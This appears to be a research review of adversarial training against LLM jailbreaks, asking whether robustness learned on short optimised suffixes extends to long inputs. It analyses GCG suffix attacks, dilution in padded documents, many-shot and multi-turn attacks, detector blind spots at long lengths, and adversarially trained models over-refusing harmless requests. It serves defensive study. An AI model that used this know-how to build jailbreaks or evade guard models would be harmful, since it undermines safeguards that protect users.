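# Generalisation of adversarial training against jailbreaks to long malicious inputs

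## Jailbreaks, adversarial training, and what counts as a long input

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the preceding tokens to assign a probability to each possible next token. Before release, most models undergo refusal training, in which developers fine-tune the model on example answers, or on human ratings of its answers, until it recognises and declines harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model produce content its safety training should make it refuse.

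Adversarial training is one of the main defences against jailbreaks. Developers search for inputs that make the model fail, then train it to respond safely to them. They mostly use short attack examples because long ones take more computation to find. Inputs to a deployed model can run to thousands of tokens, and in some systems to a million. How well the protection extends to long inputs depends a good deal on what "long" means, and researchers use the word for several different things.

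### Attack success rate

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge, nearly always another language model, decides which answers count. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, write the rate for one behaviour $y$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

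where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the attack inputs, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. They fixed the length of the answers at 512 tokens, because they found that this setting alone could change the rate by up to 30%.

Two studies can both report an "attack success rate" but measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate normally counts harmful goals achieved, and that researchers differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. In one published comparison, one attack had 392 tries at each request and the other had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 0.98.

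The judge also makes mistakes. It commits a false positive when it marks a harmless answer as harmful, and a false negative when it passes a harmful one. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

with TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks. Take two models that both fail half the time. A judge that catches 90% of one model's harmful answers and wrongly marks 30% of its harmless ones gives that model a rate of 0.60. If the same judge manages 76% and 16% on the other model, the rate comes out at 0.46, although the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that attacks with unreadable text suffer from this in particular, since they can provoke garbled replies that a judge takes for compliance.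 A comparison of short and long attacks therefore rests on the assumption that the judge errs about equally at every length, which few studies check.

### The min-max objective

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, found by optimisation and often unreadable, that an attacker appends to a harmful request to stop a model from refusing. Finding one takes a lot of computation because tokens are discrete. The algorithm has to try replacing whole tokens, rather than adjusting them gradually as it could with numbers, and the number of possible suffixes grows exponentially with their length.

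With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes. The best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to guess which token replacements to try. Mazeika and colleagues still needed 20 minutes to produce one test case against a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU.

Adversarial training puts a search of this sort inside the training loop. The general form comes from work on image classifiers, and Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, state it as

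$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the inner step of the formula searches the permitted changes $T(x)$ for the change $\delta$ that maximises the loss $L$ (the model's error). The outer step then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average of these worst-case losses.

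Language models need a variant, because the attacker is after a particular harmful text and not just any error. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, set out the version that Mazeika and colleagues introduced. Each training example holds a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $y$ and a safe answer $\tilde y$. The inner search finds

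$$\hat x^{*} = \arg\max_{\hat x\in B(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y\mid \hat x)$$

that is, the prompt within a search space $B$ that most raises the probability of the harmful answer. The outer update solves

$$\min_\theta\Big\{-\mathbb{E}_{D^{(h)}}\big[\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid \hat x^{*})+\log\big(1-p_\theta(y\mid \hat x^{*})\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D^{(u)}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\Big\}$$

The first term rewards the safe answer to the attacked prompt. The second penalises the harmful answer. If the search has found a suffix that gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.6, this term adds 0.92 to the loss, and it adds 0.05 once training has cut the probability to 0.05. The last term, the utility loss, is computed on a separate dataset $D^{(u)}$ of ordinary requests with good answers.

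Without the utility loss, a model could satisfy the rest of the formula by refusing everything. The utility loss does not fully remove that risk. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model Mazeika and colleagues had trained often refused harmless requests phrased in the grammatical style of the harmful training set.

Adversarial training against jailbreaks is not strictly a min-max problem over one function because, as Xhonneux and colleagues note, the inner search raises the probability of a chosen harmful answer instead of maximising the loss on the safe one. The search is also approximate. To save time, Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved eight of them with five rounds of GCG at each of 500 training steps, so the model learned from strong attacks but not the strongest that exist.

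The most important term in the formula for the question of length is $B$. If the search space contains only 20-token suffixes, the model never trains on 120-token suffixes, translated requests or long documents, so any protection it shows on those inputs is generalisation.

### Overfitting to an attack distribution

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe the problem in terms of empirical and population robust risk. Adversarial training reduces the empirical robust risk, which is the average worst-case loss over the training examples. The population robust risk is the same average over the whole distribution of inputs that those examples represent. A finite set of attacked prompts covers little of natural language, so the empirical risk can be low while the population risk stays high. Hu and colleagues think this is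 why a model may refuse a request with an elaborately optimised suffix but answer the same request in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

A model has overfitted to an attack distribution when it resists new examples of the attack type it was trained on but fails on another type. In an invented example, a developer trains a model on 1,000 harmful requests, each with a 20-token suffix. On 100 new requests with new 20-token suffixes, four attacks succeed. When a person rewords the same 100 requests in ordinary prose, 55 succeed. The held-out test set, the usual safeguard against overfitting, did not reveal this weakness because the same search method produced both the training attacks and the held-out ones.

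HarmBench reports a milder real case. The adversarially trained model had an average attack success rate of 5.9% against GCG, the attack used in its training, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had conventional safety training. Adversarial training also lowered the success rate of every other attack in the benchmark, but by less for attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which a second language model rewrites the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several different attacks. A longer suffix found by GCG's search is a fairly small departure from the training distribution, so resisting it is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks written in prose.

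### Refusal and detection

Besides training a model to refuse, developers build separate detectors that classify a text as safe or unsafe and can block it regardless of how the model would have responded. A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to do this. A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes the monitored model's internal activations as input. These are the numbers the model already computes as it processes the text.

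Most detectors learn from labelled examples and involve no min-max search. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a study at Google DeepMind, fit their probes by solving

$$\min_{f,\,b}\;\sum_i \mathrm{BCE}\big(\sigma(f(X_i)+b),\,\ell_i\big)$$

Here $X_i$ holds the activations for text $i$, $\ell_i$ is its label, and $\sigma$ turns the probe's score into a number between 0 and 1. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises confident wrong answers. The texts stay fixed while the probe learns, so there is no inner maximisation. After training, the researchers choose a threshold above which a text counts as unsafe.

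The same holds, on a larger scale, for classifiers that read whole exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate detectors for prompts and answers, trained on synthetic texts generated from a written list of forbidden and permitted content. The training data also include large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms. These data may well contain jailbreaks, but training does not include a new search at each update for the text that the current detector misclassifies most badly.

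Evidence about adversarial training does not automatically apply to detectors, or vice versa. Results about adversarial training concern how a model answers the worst input in a search space. A detector is trained to reduce its average loss over a collection of texts, and it classifies those texts rather than answering them. The success of short-suffix training therefore does not show that a guard model trained on short prompts can handle long ones. Nor does a guard model's failure on long documents prove that the protected model would have complied.

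Detectors make the same two kinds of error as judges. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of unsafe texts that it misses. Unsafe recall, a common measure in tests of guard models, is one minus the false negative rate. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so either rate means little without the other.

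Small false positive rates matter because nearly all traffic is harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that a newer detector system from the AI company Anthropic flagged 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor. In a million requests that is 500 interruptions instead of 3,800. (Some of the flags will have been correct, so these are not pure false positive rates.)

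Both error rates can change with length, and not necessarily together. Kramár and colleagues therefore evaluate short prompts, conversations of several turns, and long texts separately, with harmless and harmful examples of each. A single accuracy figure for all three could hide the fact that a detector does well on short prompts but misses most attacks in long texts. Their training data include short prompts and conversations of several turns, but no long texts.

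### Four senses of "long"

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, describe a 120-token suffix, about a paragraph of text, as long. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, test guard models on texts of up to 32,768 words, several hundred times as long. The added text also serves a different purpose in each case.

| What makes the input long | Scale | What added length brings |
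|---|---|---|
| An optimised suffix after a harmful request | 5 to 120 tokens in the tests by Fu and colleagues | More tokens that the attacker has chosen to defeat refusal |
| One harmful passage inside harmless text | 256 to 32,768 words in the tests by Chen and colleagues; about a million tokens at the extreme | More harmless text around the same passage |
| Many harmful demonstrations in one prompt | A handful to hundreds of examples | More examples of the behaviour that the attacker wants |
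| A conversation whose intent emerges gradually | Counted in turns | More context, with perhaps no single message that is harmful alone |

In a suffix attack, the attacker controls every added token, and a longer suffix gives the search more freedom. Training on harder suffixes is a plausible remedy. For this setting, Fu and colleagues show theoretically that the training suffix need grow only with the square root of the attack suffix's length.

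Harmless padding, by contrast, makes a harmful passage a smaller share of what the detector reads without making the passage itself more adversarial. This effect is called dilution. A harmful passage of 100 words makes up 39% of a 256-word text but 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. Chen and colleagues separated dilution from the effect of length itself by building two sets of long texts. One surrounds the harmful passage with Wikipedia text. The other repeats the passage until it fills the same space, so the harmful share stays the same as the text gets longer.

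A prompt full of harmful demonstrations resembles that repeated version more than the padded one. It may be comparatively easy for a detector to catch, since the harmful content runs throughout, but harder for the model to resist, because language models pick up patterns from examples in their prompt and each demonstration is another example of compliance.

A harmful request can be spread over several messages in a conversation, so a detector that scores each message separately can miss it, even if it handles long documents well. Cunningham and colleagues address part of this problem by judging the model's output together with the conversation that led to it, which exposes answers that look innocent in isolation. The detector's input is then longer, because it must read the whole exchange.

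## Theory: how long the training attacks must be in a simplified transformer

Fu and colleagues prove their square-root rule, that training suffixes of order $\sqrt{M}$ suffice against attack suffixes of length $M$, for a single-layer transformer that predicts numbers instead of words. This system is much simpler than a language model, which lets them derive an exact formula for the trained model. The formula shows where the square root comes from and what the model loses in becoming robust.

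The proof relies on in-context learning, a transformer's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

### Linear regression inside a prompt

Each prompt in this setting poses a small regression problem. A hidden vector $w$ with $d$ entries turns an input $x$ into a label $y = w^\top x$. The inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The model receives $N$ solved examples and a query $x_q$ with no label:

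$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_N & x_q \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zero is a placeholder for the answer. Every prompt has a new random $w$, so the model cannot memorise $w$ and has to infer it from the examples.

The model is one layer of linear self-attention. Ordinary attention scores how relevant each token is to each other token and passes the scores through a non-linear function, the softmax. Linear attention leaves the softmax out:

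$$f(E) = E + W^{V}E\cdot\frac{E^\top W^{KQ}E}{N}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W^V$ and $W^{KQ}$, and the prediction appears in the bottom right corner of the output. With the starting values that Fu and colleagues assume, the parts of these matrices that would complicate the formula stay at zero throughout training. What remains is

$$\hat y_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i^\top A\, x_q$$

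where the $d\times d$ matrix $A$ combines the surviving parts of $W^V$ and $W^{KQ}$. The model compares the query with each example's input and averages the labels, weighted by the comparison. Take one dimension, a hidden $w$ of 2, and $A=1$. From the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$ and the query 3, the model computes $\tfrac12(2\cdot 1\cdot 3 + (-2)(-1)\cdot 3) = 6$, the correct answer.

One step of gradient descent on the examples, starting from $w=0$, gives the same formula. In the experiments of *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), a trained layer of linear attention matched such a step almost perfectly. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that training converges to the best layer of this kind and gives a formula for it. Fu and colleagues extend that proof to include an attacker.

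### The suffix attack

The attacker appends $M$ more examples to the prompt. They start as genuine examples of the same task, but the attacker may shift each input $x_i$ by a vector $\delta_i$ of length at most $\epsilon$. The labels stay as they were. The robust risk is the average error under the worst choice of shifts:

$$\mathcal R(\theta, M) = \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\tfrac12\big(\hat y_q - y_q\big)^2$$

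Adversarial training minimises this risk at a fixed length $M_{\text{train}}$. The question is how large the risk becomes when a later attack perturbs $M_{\text{test}}$ points.

In the one-dimensional case, suppose the attacker appends a third example $(1, 2)$ and may move its input by up to 1. Without any shift, the model still predicts 6. Moving the input to 0 lowers the prediction to 4, and moving it to 2 raises it to 8. With $A$ halved to 0.5, the attacker can shift the prediction by 1 instead of 2, but the model now predicts 3 without an attack. A smaller $A$ makes the model less sensitive to both the attacker and the clean examples, because the same matrix multiplies both.

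### From the true loss to a formula for the trained model

The inner maximisation is hard to solve while $W^V$ and $W^{KQ}$ are still changing. The shifts enter the attention formula through both $E$ and $E^\top$ and mix with the clean data. Fu and colleagues therefore replace the true loss with an upper bound, the surrogate loss. They expand the prediction error into a clean part and three parts that contain the shifts, use the inequality $(a+b)^2\le 2(a^2+b^2)$ to separate them, and maximise each part separately.

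The surrogate in effect grants the attacker a different worst shift for each part, which no real attacker has. Lowering it still puts a ceiling on the true loss. Two of the three attack parts vanish once the unused matrix blocks are zero, which leaves

$$\tilde{\mathcal L} = 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[(\Gamma\Lambda+\epsilon^2\psi I)\,A\Lambda A^\top\big] - 4\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[A\Lambda^2\big] + 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$$

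where $\mathrm{Tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and

$$\Gamma(M) = \frac{N+M+1}{N+M}\,\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{N+M}\,I,\qquad \psi(M) = \frac{M^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{(N+M)^2}$$

$\Gamma$ accounts for the noise from having a finite number of examples, and $\psi$ accounts for the attack. Apart from the constant $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, $\psi$ is the square of the share of the context that the attacker has perturbed.

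The surrogate is a quadratic function of $A$, so completing the square yields its minimum. This is Theorem 1 of Fu and colleagues:

$$A_* = \big(\Gamma(M_{\text{train}})\Lambda + \epsilon^2\psi(M_{\text{train}})\,I\big)^{-1}\Lambda$$

They also have to show that training reaches this minimum, since $A$ is a product of two trained quantities and the loss is not convex in them. They model training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the starting values are small enough, the squared norm of the gradient is always at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between the current loss and its minimum. Training therefore cannot stall before reaching the minimum, and the gap shrinks exponentially.

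When $\epsilon=0$, the attack term disappears and $A_*$ is the solution that *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* gives for ordinary training with a prompt of $N+M_{\text{train}}$ examples. When $\epsilon>0$, adversarial training adds a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting. This is ridge regularisation, and it shrinks $A$ more strongly when the training attack is longer.

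### Where the square root comes from

Fu and colleagues next take the model trained at length $M_{\text{train}}$ and insert it into the surrogate for an attack of length $M_{\text{test}}$. They drop the middle term, which is negative and could only have lowered the result, and arrive at Theorem 2:

$$\mathcal R(\theta_*, M_{\text{test}}) \le 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big[\Lambda^3\big(\Gamma_{\text{test}}\Lambda+\epsilon^2\psi_{\text{test}}I\big)\big(\Gamma_{\text{train}}\Lambda+\epsilon^2\psi_{\text{train}}I\big)^{-2}+\Lambda\Big]$$

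The subscripts show which length goes into $\Gamma$ and $\psi$. Corollary 1 simplifies this under three further assumptions. The attack lengths in training and testing are at most of the same order as $N$, the radius $\epsilon$ is of order $\sqrt d$, and the inputs do not vary without limit in any direction. Then

$$\mathcal R(\theta_*, M_{\text{test}}) \le C_1\,d + C_2\,d^2/N + C_3\,N^2 M_{\text{test}}^2/M_{\text{train}}^4$$

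where $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants that do not depend on $d$, $N$ or the attack lengths. Only the last term contains the attack lengths, and it contains a fourth power:

$$N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4} = N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}$$

Making the attack four times as long multiplies the numerator by 16, and doubling the training length multiplies the denominator by 16, so the two changes together leave the term the same.

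In the worst case, every perturbed point pushes the prediction in the same direction, and the loss squares the total push, so the damage grows with $M_{\text{test}}^2$. Training shrinks $A$ roughly in proportion to $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$ once the attack term dominates, and the squared error contains $A$ twice, which gives the factor $1/M_{\text{train}}^4$. Training on attacks of length $M$ therefore keeps the damage from growing with $M$, even for test attacks of length up to about $M^2$.

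The result is an upper bound, so it shows that training on attacks of a certain length is enough to keep the risk below some value. It does not show whether shorter attacks would also be enough.

### A worked example

Fu and colleagues give no numerical example, so the arithmetic here is not theirs but comes from putting numbers into their formulas. Let $\Lambda$ be the identity matrix, $d=10$, $N=100$, $\epsilon^2=10$ and $M_{\text{test}}=100$, so that the attacker has perturbed half of the context. The matrix $A_*$ is then a single number $a$ times the identity. Writing

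$$g(M) = 1+\frac{11}{100+M}+\frac{100\,M^2}{(100+M)^2}$$

gives a trained weight of $a = 1/g(M_{\text{train}})$ and a bound of

$$20\left(\frac{g(100)}{g(M_{\text{train}})^2}+1\right)$$

For $M_{\text{train}}=10$, $g(10)$ is 1.926 and $g(100)$ is 26.055, so the bound is $20\,(26.055/3.711+1)\approx160$.

| Perturbed points in training | Trained weight $a$ | Bound from Theorem 2 | Worst-case error, computed directly | Error without an attack |
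|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 443 | about 72 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 160 | about 31 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 55 | about 14 | 2.79 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 21 | about 6 | 4.62 |

For attacks of length 100, training at the square root of that length, 10, lowers the bound from 443 to 160. Training at the full length lowers it to 21, so square-root training achieves about two thirds of that reduction. Training at length 20 achieves more than nine tenths of it. The corollary does not show the difference between 160 and 21, because Fu and colleagues leave its constants unspecified and the two bounds differ only by a constant factor.

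The fourth column shows how loose the bound is. The trained model is simple enough to solve for the worst attack exactly. The attacker moves every appended input as far as the radius allows along the direction of the query, and picks the signs that push the prediction further from the truth. The resulting errors are between a sixth and a third of the bounds, but they fall in the same order, so the benefit of longer training is not an artefact of the surrogate.

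### Robustness by ignoring the context

The model becomes robust by giving less weight to its examples. As the training attack gets longer, this weight falls from 0.90 to 0.04 (second column), but the error on unattacked prompts rises from 0.50 to 4.62 (last column).

A model that ignored the context and always predicted zero would have an error of 5, with or without an attack. This is below all four bounds and all four worst-case errors, so loose bounds do not explain the gap. When an attacker has perturbed half of the context and can shift each point by about its own length, any use of the context adds more error to the simplified transformer's predictions than it removes. Theorem 2 could not have shown this because its last term alone contributes $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, or 20 in the example, which is four times the error of predicting zero.

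The model cannot give the first hundred points more weight than the rest, because $A$ multiplies every example alike. A language model might learn to do the equivalent by using the request and ignoring the gibberish after it.

A newer theoretical result suggests that some loss of accuracy is not specific to this proof. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied multilayer linear transformers that sort inputs into two classes. The attacker perturbs the query and leaves the examples clean, so there is no attack length to vary. Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep model, adversarially trained over many tasks, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve, given enough examples in the prompt. A conventionally trained model does not, even with unlimited data. But adversarial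 training can lower accuracy on clean inputs even with unlimited data, and robust prediction needs more examples to get equally close to the best achievable error.

Finding the best robust classifier in that setting also involves adding a multiple of the identity to a covariance matrix before inverting it, as in Theorem 1. But a classifier uses only the sign of its score, so multiplying all its weights by 0.04 would change none of its decisions, whereas in regression it would ruin the prediction. Whether a language model refuses a request looks more like classification, so the accuracy loss in the table should not be read as a forecast for language models.

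### The length of the clean prompt

The corollary's square-root rule also requires the clean part of the prompt to stay the same length, because the last term contains $N^2$. Under that condition, an attack four times as long calls for training attacks twice as long.

The rule works well with $N=100$. In the worked example's setting, the bound is 47 for a model trained on 10 perturbed points and attacked on 25, and 55 for a model trained on 20 and attacked on 100.

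If the clean prompt grows along with the attack, from 100 points each to 400 each, doubling the training length from 20 to 40 is no longer enough, and the bound rises from 55 to 172. To bring it back to 56, the training attack has to perturb 80 points, four times as many as before. This is because $\psi$ depends on the share of the context that the attacker has perturbed, not on the number of points. If $N$ grows in proportion to $M_{\text{test}}$, the last term of the corollary becomes proportional to $(M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}})^4$, so the training length must grow in proportion to the attack length to keep that term constant.

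Experiments on less simplified transformers are consistent with this theory. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on the same kind of regression problem. Models with longer prompts were more robust to a fixed number of attacked examples, but robustness was about the same at every prompt length when the proportion of attacked examples was fixed.

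The assumption that attack lengths are at most of the order of $N$ matters for very long inputs. Fu and colleagues adopt it to keep the suffix from becoming long enough for the model to "forget" the original prompt. A suffix of many thousands of tokens after a one-sentence request breaks the assumption. If the clean text is just as long as the suffix, the assumption holds, but the training attacks must then grow in proportion to the attack, and the advantage of the square-root rule disappears. The rule fits best where a suffix of moderate length follows a request of fixed length. It gives no reason to expect that training on 20-token suffixes protects a model across a context of a million tokens.

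### An attacker without a limit on each point

Much of the argument also depends on the radius $\epsilon$. Anwar and colleagues analysed the same single-layer model, conventionally trained, without this limit. They prove that an attacker who replaces one example, anywhere in the prompt, can make the model output any number. This holds at every stage of training, and the attacker needs to choose only the input or only the label of the replaced example.

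The prediction formula shows why. Let $S$ be the sum of the contributions $y_i x_i^\top A x_q$ from the untouched examples, and suppose the attacker wants the output $y_{\text{bad}}$. A replacement with input $x_{\text{adv}}$ needs the label

$$y_{\text{adv}} = \frac{N\,y_{\text{bad}} - S}{x_{\text{adv}}^\top A\,x_q}$$

which exists unless the denominator happens to be exactly zero. In the one-dimensional case with two examples, replacing $(-1,-2)$ with $(1, 398)$ changes the prediction from 6 to 600.

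Shrinking $A$ does not prevent this attack, because the attacker can use a larger label: 798 instead of 398 if $A$ is halved. Theorem 1 offers protection only because each perturbed point has limited influence, so the attacker needs many points and their number measures the attack's strength. Without that limit, one point is enough, and it makes no sense to ask how long the training attack should be.

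Anwar and colleagues say the weakness arises because a single linear layer cannot recognise and discard outliers. Their GPT-2-style models, which had 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples per prompt, did better after adversarial training. The attacker used gradient descent to optimise its chosen examples towards a specific wrong answer. Training with three attacked examples in each prompt gave substantial robustness against seven. The models lost little accuracy on clean prompts when the training attacks altered the inputs, and a moderate amount when they altered the labels.

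So training on short attacks carried over to longer ones in a model that did not have to ignore its context. This supports the practical claim of Fu and colleagues but casts some doubt on their explanation, since larger transformers may become robust by some route other than the shrinking weight in the proof. The experiment is small, and going from three points to seven does not distinguish a square-root rule from many others. Anwar and colleagues also urge caution because linear regression is a simple task.

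### The analogy with language models

Fu and colleagues give several reasons why results from the regression problem should apply to jailbreaks. A token can be written as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, all zero except for a single 1. A prompt is then a sequence of vectors, much like the inputs $x_i$, and the next token in the text corresponds to the label. Adding an adversarial suffix token corresponds to replacing a neutral padding token with a different token. In one-hot form this is a shift of length $\sqrt2$, so the change an attacker can make at each position is bounded, as it is in the theory. Both kinds of training also aim to expose the model to suffixes that make it behave wrongly.

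The restricted attack of Fu and colleagues models a suffix jailbreak better than the unrestricted one because it puts a limit on each token. An attacker can choose any token in the vocabulary but cannot invent one a thousand times as strong as the others. A radius of $\sqrt2$ is consistent with the assumption that $\epsilon$ is of order $\sqrt d$, because in both cases the attacker can move a point by roughly its own length. A one-hot vector has length 1, and a typical input in the worked example has length of about $\sqrt{10}$.

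Fu and colleagues name two ways in which their regression setting differs from jailbreaking a language model. First, each token in a language model is both an input and the label of the token before it, whereas the regression prompt keeps inputs and labels separate. Second, a suffix jailbreak is targeted, whereas their regression attack succeeds if it causes any large error. The attack that Anwar and colleagues studied is closer to a jailbreak in this second respect because it forces a chosen output.

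A third difference is that the regression objective has no counterpart to the utility loss, and every training prompt contains an attack. Nothing therefore stops the weight from shrinking towards zero when the training attack is long. A utility term would counteract this shrinkage, but the proof does not cover whether the square-root rule would still hold with one.

Fu and Wang later applied the same kind of analysis to continuous adversarial training, which perturbs token embeddings. The more direct evidence for the original claim about suffix length comes from experiments in which Fu and colleagues varied the training and attack lengths on five language models.

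## Training experiments that vary the length of the attack

Fu and colleagues trained five open language models against suffixes of six different lengths, then attacked each trained model with suffixes of eight lengths. Their results are good evidence that training on short suffixes protects a model against longer ones found by the same search. They are much weaker evidence for the square-root relationship between training and attack lengths, or for protection against other kinds of attack.

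### Design

Fu and colleagues used chat or instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Vicuna-7B. They trained six copies of each model, one for each GCG suffix length (5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens). The harmful requests came from HarmBench's training set and the ordinary ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers.

Each copy went through 125 updates of 64 examples. In each update, eight examples were harmful requests with an adversarial suffix, paired with one of four stock refusals, and the other 56 were ordinary requests. Each copy trained on 1,000 attacked prompts. The objective rewarded the refusal but, unlike the one Mazeika and colleagues used, had no separate penalty for the harmful answer. The adversarial loss had a weight of 0.2 and the utility loss a weight of 0.8.

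To save computation, Fu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices. They applied it only to the query and key projections, the parts of a transformer that determine how strongly each token attends to the others. Training could therefore teach a model to pay less attention to the suffix, but it could not directly change the rest of the computation. This fits the theory, in which the transformer becomes robust by giving its context less weight. Retraining all the weights might change how robustness depends on attack length.

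For the tests, they took 50 harmful requests from HarmBench's test set and 50 from AdvBench, an older collection. They attacked each model with five suffix attacks at lengths of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 tokens. Six training lengths and eight attack lengths give 48 success rates for each pair of model and attack.

The model answered every attacked prompt ten times, and the attack counted as successful if the judge marked any of the ten answers as harmful. This is a demanding test because a model that gave a harmful answer 5% of the time, independently on each try, would have an attack success rate of about 40%.

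### Results against the training attack

An additional experiment on a larger model, Vicuna-13B, shows the effect of training length most clearly. The table gives the success rate of GCG, in per cent, at each attack length.

| Training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92 | 94 | 99 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| 5-token suffixes | 11 | 19 | 30 | 53 | 55 | 67 | 70 | 68 |
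| 20-token suffixes | 12 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Training on 5-token suffixes worked well against attacks of the same length but lost most of its effect against 120-token attacks. Training on 20-token suffixes kept the attack success rate at 12% or less at every length, including 120-token attacks, which were six times as long as any in training.

The main experiment shows a similar pattern. Fu and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the attack success rate and the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. When GCG was used for both training and testing, the correlation was above 0.7 for all five models, including 0.76 for Llama-3-8B and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B.

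They also report that training at length 20 reduced the success rate "by at least 30%" in every setting, for attacks of up to 120 tokens. They do not specify whether this means 30 percentage points or 30% of the original rate. If an attack originally succeeded 40% of the time, a reduction of 30% would leave a rate of 10% on the first reading and 28% on the second. The distinction hardly matters for GCG on Vicuna-13B, because the rate fell by at least 80 percentage points at every length.

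The study's p-values are often tiny ($9\times10^{-17}$ for GCG on Llama-2-7B), but they overstate the certainty because the calculation treats the 48 points as independent, although they come from only six trained copies of a model. If one training run happened to go unusually well, it would lower all eight of its points.

### Whether the exponent is one half

A high correlation with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ does not show that the square root is the right function, because many other quantities also rise with the attack length and fall with the training length. Fu and colleagues do not compare their ratio with any of them. The 16 success rates in the table above for the two trained versions of Vicuna-13B are enough to try a few. The following correlations are calculated from those rates and do not appear in the study.

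| Quantity | Correlation with attack success rate |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ | 0.97 |
| $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ | 0.90 |
| $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}^2$ | 0.98 |
| $1/M_{\text{train}}$ | 0.78 |

The last quantity ignores the attack length and still has a correlation above 0.7. The third quantity fits slightly better than the proposed ratio, although it would imply that the training length only needs to grow with the fourth root of the attack length. Sixteen points from two training runs are too few to determine which is right, but they show that a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 is weak evidence for any particular exponent.

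The correlation also tests the theorem only loosely. The length-dependent part of the corollary's bound grows with the fourth power of the ratio, whereas a Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits. A better test would find, for each attack length, the shortest training suffix that keeps the success rate below a fixed level, say 10%. If the square-root rule is right, that shortest length should double when the attack becomes four times as long.

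Longer GCG attacks did not generally work better against models trained at length 20 or 30. On Vicuna-13B trained at length 20, the success rate fell from 12% at 5 tokens to 7% at 120. On Llama-3-8B trained at length 30, it fell from 11% to 1%. The ratio rises with attack length in both cases, so the success rates should have risen too.

The search may be part of the reason. Fu and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps per attack at every length, and each step replaces one token. This is enough to revise each position in a 5-token suffix 100 times on average, but only about four times in a 120-token suffix. The long attacks may therefore have been further from the worst case than the short ones. The models may also have learned to refuse when they detect unreadable text, which is more obvious in a longer suffix. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

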